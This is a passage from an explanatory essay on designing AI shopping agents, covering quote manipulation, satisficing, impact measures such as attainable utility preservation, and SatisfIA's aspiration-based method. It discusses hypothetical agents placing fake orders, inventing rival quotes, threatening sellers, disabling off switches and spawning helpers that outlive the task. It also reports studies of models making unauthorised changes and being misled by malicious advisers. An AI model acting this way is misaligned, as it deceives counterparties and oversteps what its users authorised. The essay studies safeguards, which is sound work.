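The shop charges $797 after the first run and $865 after the second. Its three inflated quotes earn it an extra $68, even though the last two quotes were honest. In Papi's model, marketing raises a buyer's aspiration price, and here the seller needs only a few false prices to raise it.

Language models may be open to a similar trick within a single negotiation. In the grocery experiment, Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that buyers who knew the seller's limit still drifted towards his high opening price. When the seller didn't know the buyer's limit, buyers who knew the seller's limit got 32–37% of the surplus, compared with 40–53% for buyers who didn't. In another of their negotiations, a Claude seller that would have accepted $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price with a markup of only 1%. Neither result comes from an agent that stores old quotes and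 updates a threshold, but both suggest that a model wouldn't necessarily give a false quote less weight.

### Three safeguards

The agent can update its threshold more slowly, stop it from rising, or count only quotes from independent sellers. The last safeguard counts one quote per seller and takes the median, the middle value when the quotes are sorted by size. The next table applies each safeguard to the two runs.

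| How the agent sets its threshold | Market quotes | First three inflated |
|---|---|---|
| Moves a fifth of the way to each quote | $797 | $865 |
| Moves a twentieth of the way | $866 | $894 |
| Moves a fifth of the way, but only down | $797 | $841 |
| Takes the median, one quote per seller | $750 | $750 |

Slow updating cuts the gain from manipulation from $68 to $28, but the company still pays more than it would with fast updating. After five honest quotes, the slow agent's threshold is $866, slightly above the fast agent's threshold after three false ones. Slow updating protects a threshold that is already good, but it also delays the correction of one that is too high. Stimpson and Goodrich's agents played enough rounds for slow updating to work, but a company that buys five laptops a year makes too few purchases.

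Never letting the threshold rise costs the buyer nothing in the first run and saves $24 in the second. But the agent will then treat a real price rise like an inflated quote. If laptops start to cost $950, it will refuse all of them. A competitor could also send false low quotes to make the agent reject rivals' genuine offers.

The median works best here because the agent counts three quotes from one shop as one. It would fail if the seller could pose as three separate shops, since three of the five quotes would then be false and the median would be $960. The agent therefore needs a way to check who is behind each quote. Even honest sellers' quotes may not be independent if their pricing programs follow one another, as the simulated pricebots did.

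The agent can also discourage false quotes by counting only prices it could have accepted when it was ready to buy, because a seller who inflates such a quote risks losing the sale to another shop. If independent sellers keep quoting more than $900, the agent can tell the user and let her decide whether to raise the limit.

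## Can an agent bargain hard on price and still limit its impact?

Hidden, random and adaptive thresholds all try to protect a price that the agent regards as good enough. A designer could instead drop that price and apply "good enough" to everything else. The agent would have to keep its side effects, its use of resources and the scale of its actions within limits, and it would look for the lowest price it could get inside them:

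lowest price, subject to impact ≤ limit

Satisficing is meant to make agents safer by limiting harm to things their objective leaves out, and overpaying for a laptop does nothing to limit that harm. A seller who learned an agent's impact limit also couldn't use it to work out what price to charge.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies a rule of the same form to language models' answers. It maximises one main objective, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, at an acceptable level.

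### Putting a number on impact

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a measure called attainable utility preservation. It asks how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, and the agent estimates how well it could do on each one after taking the action and after doing nothing. Impact is the total change, as a share of what the agent could achieve after doing nothing:

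impact = Σ |Q<sub>i</sub>(action) − Q<sub>i</sub>(nothing)| / Σ Q<sub>i</sub>(nothing)

Here Q<sub>i</sub> is the best score the agent can expect on goal i.

Suppose laptop prices are evenly spread between $700 and $1,000. The first quote would be $850 on average, and the lowest of ten would average about $727. The agent could also place 200 fake orders, wait for the shops to buy extra stock, cancel the orders and buy a surplus laptop for $627. The table gives made-up scores out of 100 for three auxiliary goals.

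| What the agent could still do that day | After nothing | After asking for ten quotes | After 200 fake orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a printer from these shops | 90 | 89 | 30 |
| Find a laptop for another customer | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Get a quick answer from a shop's staff | 70 | 69 | 40 |
| Total change | – | 2 | 150 |

The ten quotes have an impact of 2/240, or 0.8%, and the fake orders have an impact of 62.5%. Under a 5% limit, the agent may compare the quotes but not place the fake orders.

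Turner and colleagues chose to count gains in an agent's ability as much as losses when measuring impact, because an agent that stops people from switching it off becomes better at pursuing almost any goal. A shopping agent would also add to its impact by opening accounts at fifty shops for later use.

Turner and colleagues tested the measure in five small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a square without pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, and in another it had to avoid disabling its off switch. A standard learning agent caused the unwanted side effect in three of the five worlds. An agent that used the measure and planned several steps ahead avoided it in all five, although its auxiliary goals were random and nobody had told it what counted as a side effect. A version that didn't plan ahead still disabled the off switch, because it missed effects that took more than one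 step to appear.

### What the measure gets wrong

A market is harder to predict than a gridworld. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes several problems that would affect a shopping agent.

An agent that predicts consequences in great detail may find that everything it does has a large impact. For example, shops' pricing software could treat ten quote requests as rising demand and change prices for other customers. A strict limit on impact would then stop the agent from shopping, while a loose one might allow real harm. A coarser measure of impact that ignores small price movements would help.

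The comparison with doing nothing can also discourage an agent from cleaning up after itself. Suppose the agent asks a shop to hold a laptop, then buys one elsewhere. It should now release the hold. But Turner and colleagues' measure compares each step with doing nothing at that moment, so it counts placing the hold as one change and releasing it as another. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shops and gets no credit for closing it before the wind knocks over a vase. Comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted would encourage the agent to release the hold, but also to return the laptop it bought.

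Some effects harm no one, or harm only someone who has no right to complain. A price cut from $900 to $700 costs the seller $200. If an auxiliary goal depended on the seller's profits, hard bargaining would count as impact, and the limit on impact would act as a minimum price. The designer therefore has to decide that ordinary bargaining losses don't count. As Lindner and colleagues argue, a measure of impact still needs some notion of which changes are bad.

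### A limit, a weight or a strict order

Turner and colleagues did not set a limit on impact. They multiplied it by a weight, λ, and subtracted the result from the agent's reward. For a buyer, this means choosing the plan with the lowest value of

price + λ × impact

Suppose λ is $10 per percentage point. For one laptop, the ten quotes score about $736 and the fake orders $1,252, so the agent picks the lower score and asks for quotes. For seven laptops, the fake orders are just as disruptive, but they save $700 in total and add only about $617 to the penalty, so the agent places them.

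A designer could also rank the two aims, so that the second matters only when plans tie on the first. The table compares the rules for an agent that must buy and has only these three plans.

| Rule | One laptop | Seven laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price with an impact of 5% or less | Ten quotes | Ten quotes |
| Price plus $10 per point of impact | Ten quotes | Fake orders |
| Least impact, then lowest price | First quote | First quote |
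| Lowest price, then least impact | Fake orders | Fake orders |

The right weight depends on the size of the purchase, but the limit can stay the same. In the grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that the agent never finished its task when the weight was above 1. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) observe that the original method has no principled way to choose the weight, and they propose adjusting it as the agent's mistakes are discovered.

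A limit has a different fault, because the agent will use all of it even for a trivial gain. If each quote request has an impact of about 0.08%, a 5% limit allows 60 requests. The 60th would lower the expected price by only eight cents, but the agent would still send it. Combining the limit with the $10 weight would stop the agent after 18 requests. The limit must also apply to the whole purchase, since an agent limited to 5% per action could send thousands of requests.

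None of these rules replaces a firm threshold against a single seller who knows the user's value.

### Aspirations for price and impact together

The SatisfIA project's method treats both price and impact as quantities that should fall within a range. Dima and colleagues begin with the feasible set, which contains every combination of average results that the agent could achieve. For the three laptop plans, the feasible set for price and impact is a triangle with one plan at each corner. The agent can reach any point inside it by choosing among the plans at random with the right probabilities.

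Realistic problems have far more plans and a feasible set with many corners. Dima and colleagues therefore approximate the set with a simpler shape, using one more reference plan than there are criteria. For two criteria this is again a triangle. If the user's aspiration overlaps with it, the agent can fulfil the aspiration as follows:

1. It picks one candidate action freely, for example because the action seems safe.
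2. It picks other candidates that would pull the average result back towards the aspiration if the free choice led away from it.
3. It works out a range of results to aim for after each candidate.
4. It draws one candidate at random, with probabilities that keep the overall average inside the aspiration and make the free choice as likely as possible.
5. It acts, sees what happens, and works out a new aspiration for the remaining steps.

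In the last step, the agent moves the range to fit what is still feasible and shrinks it if necessary. Suppose a company is buying one laptop today and another tomorrow. Today's will cost $700 or $800 with equal probability, and the agent can aim for any price from $700 to $900 tomorrow. The company wants the expected total to be between $1,540 and $1,560. Whatever today's laptop costs, the agent aims for $790 to $810 tomorrow. If it pays $800 for the second laptop, the total is equally likely to be $1,500 or $1,600. The average is $1,550, even though the actual total is never in the desired range.

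The guarantee covers only this average. It also holds only if the agent knows the probability of every outcome and the problem has finitely many states, none of which can recur. Sellers who change their prices after studying the agent would make its probabilities wrong.

Limiting average impact is a poor safeguard because an agent can stay within the limit and still sometimes commit fraud. Suppose the user asks for an expected price of $700 to $800 and an expected impact of at most 5%. An agent that asks for ten quotes 14 times out of 15 and places the fake orders the other time meets both conditions, with an average impact of 4.9%. If the designer also told it to minimise price, it would have a reason to do this, because the occasional fraud lowers the average price by about $7 per laptop. The limit in the original proposal must therefore apply to each plan, not to an average over plans.

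In Dima and colleagues' method, a criterion can be the probability of an event, so the user could set a stricter condition, such as keeping the chance of a serious disruption below one in a thousand. Removing fake orders from the agent's available actions would be simpler.

Making price one of the satisficing criteria lets the agent overpay again. The agent could meet the $700–$800 aspiration by taking the first quote 59% of the time and comparing ten quotes otherwise. The user would then pay almost $800 on average, although $727 was available with very little impact. A designer can narrow the price range towards the lowest feasible price, but this leaves the agent less freedom to choose safer actions.

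### Lies that cost nothing

Some ways of getting a lower price have almost no measured impact. The agent could invent a rival quote of $650, pretend that its user is a student, or threaten the shop with a bad review. If the seller gives in, every auxiliary goal may be as achievable as before. An agent that minimises price within an impact limit is still a maximiser, so it has a reason to try all of these. The models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained to maximise profit did become less honest.

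The usual reply is to permit the agent only a few actions, such as requesting a quote, sending a price, accepting a signed offer and leaving. An agent that can send only numbers can't invent a student, and software could require it to forward the signed original whenever it cites a rival's quote. Turner and colleagues warned that designers may not be able to specify every relevant constraint. That is a serious problem for a factory robot, but buying a laptop takes few kinds of action. The buyer does lose some savings, because an agent that sends only prices can't offer to collect the laptop in return for a discount.

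Telling a language model to do only what the user asked is not enough. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program checked what the model did. The models saw the request but not the list.

| Model | Completed the task | Made an unauthorised change |
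|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% |

Across all 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and the model should have asked a question first, and 8.4% on the other tasks. In one kind of task, the user asked the model to reply to a customer, and the error was to comment on a linked internal ticket as well.

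These models had tools that could make the unwanted changes. A developer can avoid many such errors by not giving the agent those tools, but a shopping agent must be able to place orders, and it would use the same tool for 200 fake orders as for one real order. The software around the agent would have to limit how often the agent can use each tool, for example by allowing one open order at a time. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes recent arguments for building information about a tool's effects into its interface. For example, the interface could label asking for a quote as harmless and placing an order as binding.

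### SatisfIA's rule against maximising

The proposal conflicts with one of SatisfIA's working hypotheses. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, a post by project members, holds that nobody should allow an artificial general intelligence to maximise any function of the state of the world or of how it changes over time. The price a user pays is part of the state of the world, so minimising it breaks the rule even when a separate limit keeps impact low. The hypothesis does allow some optimisation, such as making the agent's choices as random as its constraints permit.

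SatisfIA takes the hypothesis as a premise and doesn't claim to prove it. The hypothesis concerns systems far more capable than a shopping agent. A program with four permitted actions and one laptop to buy can't do much damage by choosing the cheapest offer. But its safety comes from the short list of actions, so each new permission weakens the argument for letting it minimise price.

The post also mentions a loophole in which an agent that never maximises could get someone else to do it, for instance by hiring a bargaining service that will do anything to get a low price. Closing the loophole would take a further rule against causing others to maximise, which the project has left aside for now.

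### Armstrong's argument

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to rewrite its own code might turn itself into a maximiser. This satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a target. A maximiser with the same scoring system has an expected score at least as high as the satisficer's, so becoming one can be an easy way to reach the target.

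In an example from a reader of the post, Sally wants an expected prize of at least nine paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she can refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5, below her target. She can meet the target only by changing how she will decide after the toss. If she became a maximiser, she would hold out for ten, which would raise her expected prize to nine.

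Other readers objected that a satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason to change. A satisficer could also choose its whole strategy before the toss and commit to refusing the nine, without rewriting anything. Armstrong concluded that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser in many situations. Another reader replied that it stays closer to an ordinary satisficer, because it can still apply its own tie-breaking rule when several strategies reach the target.

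The hard-bargaining proposal breaks ties by lowest price, so the agent is explicitly a maximiser on price. Armstrong's argument matters more for the impact limit. One of his readers pointed out that a satisficer might build a maximising helper that keeps running after the satisficer has met its goal. For example, a shopping agent could start a program that checks every shop's prices each second, then leave it running after buying the laptop. An impact measure that covered only the agent's next step might miss most of the disruption. An agent that can't edit its code, start other programs or hire other agents can't create such a helper, whatever its goals are.

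### How a seller could use the impact limit

A seller who knows about the limit can try to make shopping elsewhere look harmful. For example, he might tell the agent that each quote request takes his staff an hour, and that other shops work the same way. If the agent believes him and raises its estimate of each request's impact from 0.08% to 2%, a 5% limit allows two requests instead of 60. The lowest price it can expect to find rises from about $705 to $800.

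Bad advice can mislead models. *Under the Influence* (2026) gave agents an adviser that was sometimes malicious. Claude Opus 4.8's performance fell by 75% from its baseline when it navigated websites and by 10% when it merged code. The adviser wasn't a shop and the tasks didn't involve limiting impact, so the experiment doesn't show how often a seller could mislead an agent this way.

A seller could also use up the agent's allowance by requiring dozens of confirmations before giving a final price, leaving the agent little for contacting other shops. A designer can prevent this by counting only the contacts that the agent starts, and by setting the impact of a quote request in advance instead of letting the agent estimate it from sellers' claims.

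An agent that treats refusal as disruptive is the most vulnerable. Suppose a seller says he has specially configured a laptop and will have to scrap it if the agent doesn't pay $950. If the agent estimates the impact of refusing at 10%, refusing would exceed its limit, so it has to buy. Under Turner and colleagues' measure, doing nothing always has zero impact, so the agent can stop replying. It would lose this protection if its designer instead compared every plan with an ordinary purchase, so that buying a laptop wouldn't count as impact. Refusing would then count as impact, and the seller could make it look as disruptive as he liked.
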